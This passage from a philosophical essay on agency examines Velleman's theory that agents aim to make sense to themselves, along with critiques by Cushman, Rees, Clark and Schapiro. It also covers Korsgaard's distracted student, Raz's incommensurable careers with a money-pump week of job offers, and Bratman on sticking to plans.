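Velleman can accept a good deal of error, because an action that fails to achieve its constitutive aim is still an action. But it would be awkward for him if most actions failed. He could reply that the experiments look for small influences that people have no reason to notice, such as the position of a pair of stockings, and that people are much better at saying why they went to the shop. That is probably true, but the participants who had lied for a dollar raise a harder problem. They wanted to know why they had said the task was enjoyable, and they ended up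 satisfied with a false answer, so they failed if the aim of action is to understand oneself. Velleman could count them as successful by saying that the aim is only to have an account that seems to fit, but then it is less clear why we should call it self-understanding.

### Useful fictions

In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argues that it can be useful to invent reasons after the fact. He defines rationalisation as doing something and then coming up with the beliefs and desires that would have made it reasonable. In his view, the person creates these beliefs and desires rather than discovering them, and they are a fictional account of why the person acted.

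Cushman argues that much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, without any reasoning. These may still contain useful information, because instincts have helped our ancestors survive, habits have been rewarded and norms have lasted. But a habit only guides a person in familiar situations, whereas people can combine beliefs and desires to plan for new ones. If someone asks what would make their habitual action reasonable, and comes to believe the answer, they can use the information contained in the habit in new situations too.

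Suppose Larry gets his hair cut before interviews only because his mother always sent him to the barber before anything important. One day he wonders why he does it and wrongly decides it is because people judge strangers by how tidy they look. But people may well judge strangers this way, and the next time he meets a new landlord he will know to wear a clean shirt.

This proposal explains why people might be so ready to rationalise even if they are not very interested in the truth about themselves. It also fits the finding that deceived participants later chose the face they had defended. But the benefit depends on whether there was anything to learn from the action. A shopper who decides that the stockings on the right had the better knit has come to believe something false about stockings. The researchers deliberately gave people's behaviour causes that were no guide to anything, so the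 experiments show rationalisation at its worst and can't establish how often it is useful in ordinary life.

Cushman and Velleman both think that making sense of one's behaviour helps to shape what one does later, but they disagree about its purpose. Cushman thinks successful rationalisation gives a person better beliefs and desires for the future, and it doesn't matter much if he is wrong about the past. Velleman thinks the purpose is to understand what one is doing, which a false explanation can at best seem to achieve.

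### People and other possible agents

Velleman intends his theory to hold for any agent, but all of these experiments were on people, and many of the participants were students or schoolchildren. Even if every study had supported him, they would show only that human beings have a motive for making sense to themselves. Setiya doubted that a creature needs this motive to act for reasons, and the experiments could not show that it does.

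Velleman is aware of this gap. He says his arguments might be of interest even if Lecky is wrong about people, because they would still show that something *could* satisfy our concept of an agent. But he has found that philosophers don't care much for an account of purely possible agents, which is why he turned to psychology.

Experiments alone couldn't refute Velleman. Suppose psychologists found someone who seemed to be like Ally's bidder at the auction, with no drive to understand himself. Velleman could answer that the man has the drive after all, or that his behaviour is mere activity. Psychologists could test the first answer, perhaps by seeing whether unexplained behaviour ever bothers him. But even if it never did, another experiment on him couldn't show whether his bid for the alarm clock was an action in the full sense.

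## The improvising actor: self-understanding and consistent character

Most of these experiments looked at what people did after accepting a single description of themselves. In *How We Get Along* (2009), Velleman extends the idea to a person's whole character and to how people deal with one another. The book opens with someone who is crying uncontrollably, then gets hold of himself and settles down to have a good cry. Velleman explains in *Responses to Critics* (2014) that grief alone produced the first tears. Then the person saw what he was crying about, so crying made sense to him, and this helped to keep him crying. If he hadn't been able to think of anything to cry about, he would have wondered what was going on, and his tears would have tapered off.

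Velleman compares this person to an actor and reaches his model of an agent in three steps:

1. A *method actor* works himself into feeling his character's grief, and then cries as that character would.
2. An *improvising* method actor does the same without a script. He makes up what his character does as well as how he does it, and if he falls out of character the scene stops making sense.
3. Finally, the improviser plays himself. His grief and his circumstances are real, and the audience he has to satisfy is, in the first instance, himself.

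In the chapter *Reflecting*, Velleman (2009) describes squeezing the "doubleness" out of an actor, so that player, character and audience are the same person. An agent does what would make sense for someone with his wants, habits, feelings and traits. Because he is also the audience, he can make things easy for himself by doing what he is already prepared to understand.

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this plausible for crying but not for eating a bagel. When he is hungry and bites into a bagel, eating it makes sense, but he isn't *trying* to do something that makes sense, and to say that he is would give him "one thought too many". Velleman answers this in a passage of the book that Clark (2014) quotes in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*. Nobody can pursue efficiency alone. We pursue other things, which we want for themselves, and try to do so efficiently.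 Likewise, the hungry man wants the bagel for itself, and his interest in making sense affects only how he goes about getting it.

Velleman adds that this interest is largely unconscious, and calls practical reasoning "the conscious tip of this unconscious iceberg". He cites as evidence cognitive dissonance and related effects, which in 2014 he considered perhaps the most robust finding in social psychology. The study by 39 laboratories makes that assessment hard to maintain. His reply means the hungry man need not have the extra thought in mind, but it also makes it harder to tell whether he has the motive at all.

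### A conversation at Gus's

In *Interacting* (2009), Velleman asks what difference it should make to me that you are a rational agent too. He thinks I should regard you as a fellow improviser, whereas a decision theorist would have me predict what you will do in light of your predictions about me, and Kant would have me respect you as an end in yourself. To deal with you, I need to understand you in terms of your wants, plans, values and habits, and you need to understand me in the same way. So, as Velleman points out in *Theory* (2009), having an understandable reply to you can depend on my understanding your replies, which can depend in turn on my having made myself understood to you.

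An invented conversation shows how this might work. Larry sells cars. On the Saturday before his interview he is in Gus's chair, and he mentions that the new job, at a charity, pays less than his present one. Gus asks why he wants it. Larry has never put this into words. He is bored, his manager annoys him, and he has felt vaguely uneasy about some of his customers. Any of these would do as an answer. He says he is tired of talking people into debt. Gus can understand that, and so can Larry, whose unease becomes more definite now that he has said it aloud. (Velleman thinks vague reactions often crystallise into particular attitudes when people act on them.)

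Gus then mentions that his nephew is about to borrow a lot of money for a car from Larry's own dealership. Two minutes earlier, Larry could have called it a lovely car and looked forward to his commission. If he does that now, he will puzzle Gus and have trouble explaining it to himself. Offering to look over the loan makes sense to both of them. It also helps Gus, who might have thought it rude to ask a salesman for advice against a sale but can now fetch the papers.

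A month later, the charity offers Larry the job and the dealership offers him a raise to stay. He would like the money. But he has told Gus and himself that he is tired of talking people into debt, he has already acted on this once, and Gus is going to ask him about it. If he stays, he will want an explanation they can both follow, such as a baby on the way. His desire to make sense to himself strengthens his motive to leave, but he may still stay just for the money.

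Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, describes a similar case involving only one person. A man tells himself in the morning that he is turning over a new leaf and will run more and go to the pub less. That evening, when he has to choose between a run and the pub, he remembers this and takes it into account. If people often do this, they will tend to keep goals that fit what they have said and done before.

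Ward also discusses a robot called Gilbert, which gives a running commentary on its own activities. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that the self, in a robot like this and in us, is only the fictional hero of such a commentary. Velleman replies that the commentary can affect what Gilbert does. If Gilbert has announced that it is going to the closet for batteries, and a memory of the announcement tips the balance towards going rather than saving energy, it has made the story true. Velleman regards a system that works like this as a genuine agent.

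### Making more sense by getting worse

Suppose Larry had told Gus that he loves talking people into cars they can't afford, and that he wants the new job because he could do more of it there. Then honest advice to the nephew would have been puzzling, and steering him towards the biggest loan would have been in character. Larry's wish to make sense to himself doesn't favour either character over the other.

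According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Velleman argues that people understand themselves more simply and reliably when they improvise honestly together, using familiar scenarios that everybody knows how to take part in. So there is rational pressure towards ways of life with "universality, transparency, and mutuality". For example, customers can't understand a salesman who hides what he is doing, and he has to keep track of two versions of himself.

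This is a fair point against secret vice, but it is weaker against open vice. Gus would understand the predatory Larry, so he would keep his nephew away from him. A community can also share a bad way of life. The reviewer's example is a committed racist who can't make sense of herself sharing a drinking fountain with people she looks down on. He also reports Velleman's view that people should not give up traditional gender roles if they can't make good, honest sense of themselves without them.

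In *Acting*, Velleman (2009) says that rational agency induces moral patterns in our way of life without mandating them, through a gradual and contingent process of reasoning together. On Clark's reading, he expects this only "in the very long run". One cruel man who makes sense is therefore no counterexample, but the claim also gives us no reason to expect any particular person's goals to improve as he becomes easier to understand.

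The best-known critique of the book on this point is Clea Rees's *Are intelligible agents square?* (2014), whose title presumably comes from Velleman's complaint that philosophers had mistaken "a square" for agents in general. Rees argues, first, that an agent may deliberately act in ways that fit neither her own conception of herself nor anyone else's conception of her. For example, a cautious, modest woman might sign up to perform at a comedy club because she is sick of being so predictable, even though neither she nor her friends would have thought her capable of it.

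Velleman can reply that her being sick of it explains what she does. He uses "in character" broadly, to include what a person feels at the moment as well as her lasting traits. This probably saves the claim that her action makes sense to her. The drawback is that if a fit of impatience with one's own character counts as part of that character, people can act in character without being very consistent from one month to the next.

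In her second argument, Rees holds that some vicious people would make no more sense to themselves or to others if they reformed, and that an agent may even make more sense by becoming more vicious. For example, a salesman might cheat nine customers out of ten and spare the tenth for no reason he or his colleagues can discover. He would be easier to understand if he cheated everyone.

Rees also questions Velleman's assumption that a person whose laziness frustrates her ambitions would understand herself best if she overcame the laziness. Perhaps she could give up the ambitions instead. Rees doubts that overcoming a vice one admits to will always make more sense than other ways of resolving such a conflict. Her doubt seems justified, because if the woman has been lazy for twenty years and only recently became ambitious, her ambitions seem more out of character than her laziness.

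Velleman might try to rule out bad goals by saying that they aren't worth valuing. He holds that what is valuable is whatever it makes sense to value, as what is funny is whatever it makes sense to laugh at. Another commentator, Justin D'Arms, tested this with the example of a man who laughs at a woman's joke at a party, knowing that he is laughing partly because he finds her attractive. His laughter makes sense, but the next day he can see that the joke wasn't funny. Velleman answers, with D'Arms's help, that we should set aside influences that alter many of our responses in predictable ways, such as drink, moods and attraction. Then laughing at the joke no longer makes sense. But a cruel man's pleasure in someone's humiliation may be one of his most characteristic responses rather than a result of such influences, so it will make just as much sense once we set them aside.

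Under this model, an agent's goals don't have to be stable either. If a man thinks of himself as fickle, and his friends tell stories about his abandoned hobbies, his giving up the cello after three weeks makes perfect sense.

### Clark and the shrimp Alfredo

Clark's objection came in an *Abstracta* symposium on the book, in which D'Arms and Tamar Schapiro also took part. It concerns Velleman's attempt to show that some reasons hold for everyone. Bernard Williams had argued that a reason must connect with some motive that a person already has or could reach from his present motives by sound deliberation. Since people's motives differ, their reasons seem bound to differ too. Velleman accepts Williams's premise but thinks that a creature without the desire for self-understanding would not be an agent, and so would have no reasons. Any reasons that depend on this motive alone would therefore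 hold for every agent.

Clark grants Velleman's accounts of action and of reasons for the sake of argument, but denies that they establish any such shared motive. He compares agents with people who search for things. Someone searching for her keys wants to find her keys, and someone searching for your dog wants to find your dog, but it doesn't follow that there is something all searchers want to find. Nor do they need a general desire to find things. Somebody with that desire might look for the world's largest frying pan just to have found something, but people don't usually start searching for that sort of reason.

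Clark thinks action is similar. Suppose he is making shrimp Alfredo and sighing without noticing it. On Velleman's account, his cooking is an action because he is trying to cook in a way he can understand. But he is not making shrimp Alfredo in an attempt to sigh intelligibly. So his aim seems to concern only his cooking, and people who have never heard of shrimp Alfredo don't share it. Clark therefore separates two claims:

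- *Local*: whatever someone is doing, if doing it is an action of hers, she has the motive of understanding what she does in that respect.
- *Global*: there is some one motive that anyone who acts at all must have.

The local claim doesn't entail the global one, just as the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't entail that one person is everybody's mother. Clark argues that Velleman's theory supports the local claim, but that Velleman's argument against Williams requires the global one.

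Velleman agrees that agents don't try to do as many intelligible things as possible, just as rational believers don't go around collecting truths. An agent needs some motive for doing a thing besides its making sense. The aim is to do things *only if* they make sense. But Velleman insists that this aim has a general form, "For all actions x, to do x only if I understand doing x", and that Clark's aim in the kitchen comes from substituting shrimp Alfredo for x. Searching is different because people have no aim of finding a thing until they decide to look for it. An agent already aims to do something only if it will make sense as soon as the question of whether to do it arises, and he can satisfy this aim by not doing it.

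Velleman also points out that an aim confined to one action couldn't help anyone choose between two. While Larry is still deciding between a haircut and a swim, he can't be aiming only to understand his haircut. That is right, but Clark could reply that Larry's aim is still confined to the options in front of him, and that someone choosing between other options has a different aim. That leaves Velleman's argument that we have a general desire to understand the world, ourselves included, which explains why the same kind of aim is present in every choice. This may well be true of human beings. Clark suggests that Velleman could stop claiming that no agent of any kind could lack this desire, and claim only that *people* can't help wanting to understand themselves, which Velleman also believes.

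Even if every agent had the general aim of understanding himself, agents might have no reasons in common. Clark notes that what makes sense for someone may always depend on desires he just happens to have. The honest Larry and the predatory Larry both want to understand themselves, and this gives them opposite reasons about Gus's nephew. People could still drift towards morality over the centuries, but perhaps only because their desires would change.

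### An hour of online shopping

In *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, Schapiro (2014) agrees with Velleman that being an agent takes continual work, but she doubts that the work consists in staying in character.

Her doubts begin with the comparison to actors. Bad acting seldom puzzles an audience. A spectator who has embarrassed himself in community theatre understands all too well what is happening on stage. He is bored and disappointed because he had hoped to escape into the world of the play. Velleman replies that audiences can't do this unless they find the characters believable, and that believable characters behave in ways that make sense given their traits, feelings and circumstances. That is why actors ask, "What's my motivation?" This seems a good enough defence of the comparison, which Velleman never meant to be perfect, but it leaves open what people have to work at offstage.

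Schapiro imagines sitting down, determined to grade a stack of papers, and finding after an hour that she has only browsed the web, answered e-mails and shopped online. She might say, "I don't know what I've been doing!" It would be odd to say this if she had finished the papers, even if she were surprised that she had. So weakness of will seems to involve some failure of self-understanding. Schapiro suggests that parts of her are not communicating properly. If so, the work of agency would be to get those parts to act together, as Plato thought. Velleman rejects this view because he holds that other animals also have conflicting motives, so overcoming conflict can't be the special task of a rational agent.

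Velleman answers that a failure to know what one has been doing is "precisely what I have in mind". He thinks people get used to believing things about themselves that aren't true yet and relying on them to become true, and sometimes don't notice when this stops happening. Schapiro expected to grade, but her expectation didn't lead her to do it.

This describes someone who believed that she would grade the papers. Suppose instead that she knows she always shops when she has grading to do. Then shopping for an hour is in character, and she can understand it without effort. Grading the papers would take effort and be out of character. Velleman could point to other things about her, such as her pride in her teaching, that would make grading intelligible too. But if she could make sense of either shopping or grading, her effort must go into something other than making sense of what she does.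 Schapiro's doubt therefore seems right about people who know their own weaknesses.

### A miser who starts to give

A miser considering giving money away for the first time has a similar difficulty. Boswell's miser saw that it would be charitable to pay his employees bonuses and was entirely unmoved. If he found himself writing them cheques one morning, with no idea why, then on Velleman's theory he ought to be puzzled and stop. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews concludes that people can change on this view, but against a rational pressure to stay as they are. So for the miser to reform intentionally, generosity must first become intelligible to him.

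A miser may already have a motive he could express by giving. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, a ghost shows Scrooge his younger self as a lonely schoolboy, and Scrooge says he wishes he had given something to the boy who sang a carol at his door the night before. He is still a miser, but he can understand this wish because he has just pitied a lonely boy. Another miser might hoard money because he is terrified of being poor. If he realises that his employees have the same fear, he can make sense of paying them a bonus as the act of someone who knows what that fear is like.

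He may also be ashamed of his meanness and want to get rid of it. A gift would then be unlike anything he has done before, but it would be what a man trying to be less mean would do. In the same way, a person's wish to change can make sense of their first morning run, even though they have never run before.

Or the miser might start to think of himself as generous and hope that it becomes true. Velleman approves of such wishful thinking when it works, as when someone becomes brave by believing that he is. He also allows people who are trying out a new way of life an initial period of pretence. Schapiro asks why we should call such a person authentic, rather than say that he is giving up some authenticity now to have more later. Her description fits the miser better, since for the time being he would be playing someone else. He could also fail, by telling everybody that he is generous and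 then finding that he can't hand over the cheque.

The miser doesn't need to understand his whole future character before he begins giving. Velleman calls practical reasoning an experimental discipline, in which people find clearer and more coherent ways of living by trying them out. What it makes sense to do and what it makes sense to value depend on each other. The miser might give a small amount out of pity and discover that he enjoys seeing what people do with it. That enjoyment can help him make sense of a larger gift, which would have baffled him a month earlier.

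It might also help that a reformed miser makes a good story. Ward reports that Velleman once thought making sense as a story was just a more appealing description of making psychological sense, but later separated the two. A story has an emotional shape, so a happy ending could turn the miser's mean years into something he had to overcome. In *Meaning*, Velleman (2009) assumes that a story can't make sense unless its characters' actions make psychological sense, so the miser can't reform for the sake of the ending alone. A good story can also end with the miser dying as mean as ever, and Velleman thinks people persist with failing projects partly because giving up would leave that part of their lives without a proper ending.

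Pity, shame and a few experiments could make generosity intelligible to the miser in advance, but not necessarily *more* intelligible than meanness. He could get rid of his shame, as Rees's lazy woman might get rid of her ambitions.

The coherence that Velleman's model supports is therefore a fit between what a person does and the character he takes himself to have, reinforced by what the people around him can understand. It leaves open whether his goals are good, whether he could achieve them all, and how he ranks them. Velleman asks for less unity than some other philosophers do. Plato wanted the parts of the soul to cooperate, and Harry Frankfurt wants a person to identify with one of his conflicting desires, whereas Velleman asks only that an agent portray himself knowingly and without pretence. He accepts that ambivalence isn't always a fault. A miser who knows he is torn between pity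 and reluctance to part with his money can stay in character by giving half of what he had meant to give and grumbling about it.

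## The distracted student and the choice of career: whether intelligible ends fit together

A miser torn between pity and thrift can at least give away half, but Jeremy, an imaginary college student in Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009), wants several things in one evening and gets almost none of them. He sits down to study for an exam but is restless, so he goes for a walk first. He passes a bookshop, sees an enticing title and goes in to look at the book. Before he finds it, he runs into his friend Neil, who invites him for a beer next door. Jeremy decides to have just one. While he waits for it, the noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home without the beer, and now his head hurts too much for him to study.

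At each point along the way, Jeremy could have given a sensible answer to the question "Why are you doing that?" Fresh air would help him concentrate, the book looked good, and Neil was a friend. But his actions served no single purpose. The man at the pump, by contrast, moves his arm, works the handle and fills the cistern all to poison the household. Jeremy took the walk to study better, but he went into the bookshop and the bar only because he happened to be passing.

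The student could have achieved all his goals that evening. If he sat down at seven, twenty minutes of walking, ten with the book and three quarters of an hour in the bar would have brought him back to his desk by a quarter past eight, with most of the evening left. Larry, by contrast, couldn't buy all three of the things he wanted, a haircut, lunch and a theatre ticket, with 40 pounds.

### Acting as a whole person

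Korsgaard thinks Jeremy's problem is that each of his impulses leads him to do something that "completely undercuts the satisfaction of the last one". In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, a long review of her book, Garnett (2011) quotes the story in full and asks in what sense Jeremy is disunified, rather than just having a frustrating evening.

Her answer depends on a theory of action. To act, she thinks, is to make yourself the cause of some end. You must be effective, that is, take suitable means to the end. You must also be autonomous, which means that *you* produce the movement, and not some force at work in you, like a craving.

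To show what autonomy requires, Korsgaard imagines someone who wants to do two incompatible things. If the stronger desire simply wins, he has only watched the conflict and hasn't chosen anything. To regard the choice as his own, he has to identify with some principle for choosing between his desires. She thinks this principle must be general, because someone who identified with each impulse as it came, and with nothing that lasted, would be "a mere heap" of impulses, and there would be nobody to act.

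Korsgaard's *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* gives a more practical reason why people need to be unified. Surgeons sometimes cut the nerves connecting the two halves of a patient's brain. Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the two halves disagree about what to do and each sends its own orders to the limbs. Neither half will get anything done until they agree. A person must be one agent at any given time because she has to act and has only one body to act with.

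People also need unity over time, because most of what matters to them takes time. Nobody can have a career or a friendship in an instant, and even regular exercise makes sense only if the person who exercises today will be around to enjoy better health later. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the order we usually suppose, that someone leads one life because she is one person.

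Jeremy has a principle, which is to do whatever he most wants to do at the moment, so he is not a mere heap. Korsgaard calls this kind of character the *democratic* soul, a name she takes from Plato's comparison of kinds of character with kinds of city. In her view, such a principle unifies a person poorly. She compares an agent to a house, which can be a poor house and still be a house. In a later paper, she says that a thing must meet the standards for its kind "at least to some extent" to belong to that kind. So Jeremy acts, but his actions are defective *as actions*, because a good action, according to Korsgaard (1999) in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, is one that the agent chooses in a way that unifies her.

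### What Jeremy lacks

Any sensible theory must accept that Jeremy acts when he goes for a walk to clear his head. Korsgaard does accept this, because she allows that agents can be unified to a greater or lesser degree. Her critics therefore can't object merely that he acts. They need to show that action as such doesn't require what he lacks.

Garnett first considers whether Jeremy fails to take the means to his ends, since he wants to pass his examination but doesn't study. Someone whose principle is to follow his strongest desire gives up studying as soon as he wants something else more. He never refuses the means to an end he has at the time, but he never sticks to an end either.

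Korsgaard (2008) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that reason can oblige us to pursue our ends effectively only if it also obliges us to have certain ends. This fits Jeremy's case, because if he may drop an end whenever a stronger desire comes along, the rule that he must take the means to his ends never obliges him to do anything he doesn't feel like doing.

But on Korsgaard's own view, unity takes more than holding on to one's ends. She follows Plato in ranking the tyrant below Jeremy, although a tyrant may pursue power for decades without distraction. And the just or *aristocratic* person, whom Plato ranks highest, stays willing to give up particular ends. If she has promised to meet a friend, she will break the promise if she learns that this is the only way to save the world. She is firmly committed only to her principle of doing what is just, and Jeremy could be as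 firmly committed to doing what he most wants.

Garnett also describes a just person who has exactly Jeremy's evening. Suppose the book is a rare edition that Jeremy has long wanted to give his father, and that he is in love with Neil. He puts off studying because the book may be gone tomorrow, and then risks losing the book because he doesn't want to rebuff Neil. Then he gets the headache. Unlike the original Jeremy, he has weighed his projects against one another at every turn, but he ends up no better off. So if there is a kind of unity that only the thoughtful Jeremy has, it isn't what makes an evening successful.

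Korsgaard could accept that and say that the thoughtful Jeremy at least authored his failure. But then she needs an argument that every agent is trying to achieve *this* kind of unity, and Garnett thinks she moves too quickly from one kind to another. The architect Frank Gehry designed his own house in Santa Monica so that its parts would clash. A house needs some kind of unity, or it would be a pile of bricks, but it doesn't follow that Gehry's house is defective. Republican constitutions deliberately divide power between institutions, and they aren't defective either. Likewise, an agent may need enough unity to do one thing at a time without needing a principle that keeps all her projects in harmony.

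The student may not even need a general principle to do one thing at a time. Garnett recalls a mother, described by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who decides that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption but then can't bring herself to sign the papers. She still thinks the reasons favour adoption, but she wants to keep *this* child, and she wants that desire to move her now, without supposing that other mothers should do the same or that she would do it again. Korsgaard would have to say either that the mother was following a general principle after all or that she wasn't acting. Neither is believable, since few things a person does are more fully her own than this mother's refusal to sign.

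The mother knows what she is doing and why she wants to do it, so her case is a difficulty for Korsgaard but not for the claim that people act on ends that make sense to them.

### The lawyer and the clarinettist

Jeremy might have done better if he had thought about what he wanted most. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), discusses choices that thinking doesn't settle. In one of his examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, someone could be equally successful as a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either, so Raz counts them as incommensurable.

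The usual argument against calling the two careers equal is the *small-improvement argument*. Suppose Nora can join a law firm at 60,000 pounds a year or play the clarinet in an orchestra.

1. The legal post at 60,000 is not better than the clarinet, and the clarinet is not better than the legal post.
2. The same legal post at 61,000 is better than the post at 60,000.
3. If the post at 60,000 and the clarinet were equally good, the post at 61,000 would be better than the clarinet, since whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other.
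4. But the post at 61,000 is not better than the clarinet. Another thousand pounds doesn't tell Nora what to do with her life.
5. So the post at 60,000 and the clarinet are not equally good.

If two options are exactly equal, a slight improvement to either one makes it the better choice. Nora's two careers aren't equal in this sense, because some fairly large changes in salary might leave her as undecided as before.

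A critic may reply that one career *is* better for Nora and that she just can't tell which. An extra thousand pounds would then leave her undecided because it wouldn't help her find out. This reply is hard to refute, because people don't know how their careers will turn out. But Nora might learn all she could about both lives from dozens of lawyers and musicians, until she was no longer uncertain about the facts, and still find it hard to choose. Other critics say that it is vague which career is better, in the way that it can be vague which of two men is balder. In practice this makes little difference to Nora, who still can't truthfully say that either career is better.

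Nora's ranking is incomplete, in the sense used earlier for coherence among goals. It isn't intransitive, because she ranks only the two legal posts against each other, and she ranks those sensibly.

### A week of job offers

Now suppose the offers reach Nora one at a time. On Monday she holds the post at 61,000. On Tuesday the orchestra offers her a place on condition that she gives up the post. The post isn't better than the clarinet, so she may accept, and she does. On Wednesday the law firm offers her the same post again at 60,000. The clarinet isn't better than that, so she may accept, and she does. She now has the same job at a thousand pounds less, which is worse by her own ranking, although she never exchanged an option for one she ranked below it.

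On Thursday the firm offers to restore the extra thousand a year if she pays a 500-pound fee for the paperwork. She would gain by this, so she pays. On Friday the orchestra calls, and the cycle begins again. Each cycle leaves her where she was on Monday, but 500 pounds poorer, and in principle she could repeat it until she ran out of money.

Each of Nora's moves makes sense by every standard philosophers have proposed, but she can't explain why anyone would make all of them. She knows what she is doing, and she sees a point in both a life of music and a steady income. She may even be able to explain both by her character, if she comes from a musical family and has always worried about money.

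A defender of the guise of the good might say that Nora saw some good in each move but should have considered the whole week. That would help if she had known on Monday what was coming, since she could then have ruled out taking the orchestra's offer and then the lower salary. But she learned of the offers one by one. On Wednesday the post at 61,000 was gone, and she had to choose between the clarinet and the post at 60,000, which her reasons still didn't settle.

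### Choosing without a stronger reason

Some philosophers would deny that Nora can be in this position. *Beyond 'Rationalism'* (Bridges 2023) examines an argument that Raz attributes to a *rationalist*, who thinks that people typically do what they think they have the strongest reasons to do. The rationalist argues that if Nora's reasons don't favour the clarinet over the law, they can't explain why she chose the clarinet. Her choice would then be unintelligible to her and would seem like something that happened to her.

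This version of the Intelligibility Constraint is too demanding, because it holds that an action makes sense to someone only if she can explain why she did it *rather than anything else she could have done*. If that were right, people could act for reasons only when they had ranked one option above all the others, and intelligible action would require much more coherence than anyone has claimed for it so far. Someone who takes a tin of tomato soup from a shelf of identical tins has no reason to take that tin over the one beside it, so her action would be unintelligible on this view. Yet nobody would say that taking the tin merely happened to her.

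Raz thinks Nora's position is normal. People usually have several options that their reasons support, none more strongly than the rest. Reasons make options *eligible*, and the will then chooses among them. On this classical conception, as he calls it, the will does more than follow reason, but choosing one eligible option over another doesn't go against reason. Nora may choose the clarinet because she wants to play it, in what Raz calls a thick sense of wanting. She has an attachment to it that reason allows but doesn't require.

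Bridges agrees with Raz that reasons seldom single out one option, but thinks Raz has kept one of the rationalist's mistakes. Raz still assumes that a complete explanation of an action must explain why the agent did that and not something else. Since the agent's reasons can't explain this, Raz appeals to the will. Bridges suggests dropping the assumption.

Bridges gives the example of a woman who drove downtown. Asked why, she says she wanted a haircut, and often that is all the questioner wanted to know. But he might ask why she didn't take the train, and she might say that the new timetable is too inconvenient. He might then ask why the city has such a bad timetable, and soon they are discussing the mayor's handling of the budget. All of this bears on why she drove. Bridges concludes that an explanation is complete only relative to some gap in somebody's understanding. A person's reason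 explains what point the action has for her, which fills one such gap. It doesn't have to explain why she didn't do something else that had a different point.

This seems right about what it takes for an action to make sense to the person doing it. If someone asks Nora why she plays the clarinet, she can say that she loves making music with other people. That is her reason, even if she could have given an equally good one for choosing law. Dave couldn't tell the driver why he was kneeling in the road, but not because he had failed to compare kneeling with standing up.

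Raz's will may still have a place in psychology. Something presumably led Nora to choose the clarinet, even if it was only her mood that morning, and it is reasonable to ask what. But she may have played for a reason of her own even if she knew no more about this influence than the shoppers knew about the effect of position on their choice of stockings.

But neither Raz nor Bridges solves Nora's problem. If an action can make sense to someone who has no reason to prefer it to the alternatives, Nora can understand both her choice of the clarinet on Tuesday and her choice of the law on Wednesday. Rationalism would have prevented the problem by ruling out choices like hers. Without it, we need another account of what keeps people from switching back and forth between ends.

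### Sticking to a plan

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people make plans because they have limited time to think and need to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later and with what other people are doing. A plan usually starts out with most of the details missing. Once Nora intends to be a lawyer, she has to work out where to live and which examinations to take, and she can rule out anything that conflicts with being a lawyer, like touring with an orchestra all winter. Plans can help in this way only if people don't keep reopening them. Someone who reconsiders her career every time the telephone rings can't rely on that decision when she makes others.

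Bratman's theory doesn't imply that deciding on law makes it the better career for Nora. He denies that people create a new reason for doing something just by intending to do it, since otherwise a man could give himself a reason to do something stupid by deciding to do it. Nora's plan settles a question her reasons left open, and for most purposes that is enough. It also lets other people rely on her, which they can't do while she changes jobs every day.

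A rule of never changing her plan except for something better seems much too strict. It would keep her in the post at 61,000, or in the orchestra if the orchestra's offer had come first. But it would also mean that someone who drifted into law at 22 should never leave it for music, just because music is no better.

A more permissive rule is never to accept an option that is worse than one she has already turned down for the sake of her present plan. This rule lets her leave the law for the orchestra on Tuesday but stops her from going back for less on Wednesday. It requires her only to remember Monday, but it is hard to explain why Monday should matter. The post at 61,000 no longer exists, and neither of the two options she still has is better than the other. Suppose Nora played in the orchestra for twenty years and the firm then offered her a job at 60,000. It would be odd for her to turn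 it down because of an offer that lapsed two decades earlier.

The difference seems to be that after twenty years she has had the good of being a clarinettist, whereas on Wednesday she has had nothing in return for what she gave up. If so, Nora has to think of the week as a whole to see what is wrong with it. This supports Korsgaard's idea that someone who acts over time must treat her earlier and later choices as belonging to one life. Nora needs to remember what she has given up and care whether she got anything for it, but the case doesn't show that she also needs a single principle for all her choices.

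Bratman's theory can also explain Jeremy's mistake as a failure of planning, without saying that he was only barely an agent. If he had planned to walk round the block and be back by half past seven, he would have had a reason to refuse Neil's invitation without comparing the value of beer with the value of a degree. Instead, he reconsidered what to do whenever something new attracted him.

Plans have limits when people's values change. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit vast estates and plans to give them to the peasants. He expects to become more conservative as he gets older, so he signs a contract that will give the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself, because he treats his own future reasons as mere obstacles. Garnett replies that even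 a perfectly virtuous person might learn that she was about to suffer a moral collapse, and she might then have a duty to limit the damage her future self could do. Her life would be divided, but not because of any fault in how she was choosing.

The young nobleman's end makes sense to him, and his wish to keep his estates will make sense to him when he is old, but no plan can serve both. The young man and the old man could even understand each other, since the young man can predict quite well why he will one day want to keep the land.

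### How much unity an agent needs

Mosdell (2012), in *Representing Ourselves as Rational Agents*, rejects the assumption, common in this discussion, that a rational agent must be unified, with reasons that all fit a single account. He compares theories of agency with scientific models. Anatomy students learn about the circulation from colour-coded plastic blood vessels. The model shows where the vessels go but misrepresents what they are made of, which is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the plastic for a feature of the body. Plato's comparison of a soul with a city has the same drawback. It helps us think about how desires and goals work together, but someone who takes it too literally will believe there are little people inside the head.

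Mosdell points out that true theories remain true when combined, but that models don't combine in this way because each distorts something. He therefore thinks we need several models of agency, just as an atlas needs several maps. He treats making sense of oneself and organising one's activities over time as separate capacities, both of them necessary. If he is right, we shouldn't expect either capacity to substitute for the other, and Jeremy may understand himself very well but still be very bad at organising an evening.

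This is a useful warning, but it doesn't by itself show that an agent's goals may conflict. We might need several models to describe an agent even if its goals fit together. Korsgaard could agree that no one model captures everything about agency and still hold that a good agent is unified. To answer her, we would have to show that people sometimes do better with less unity.

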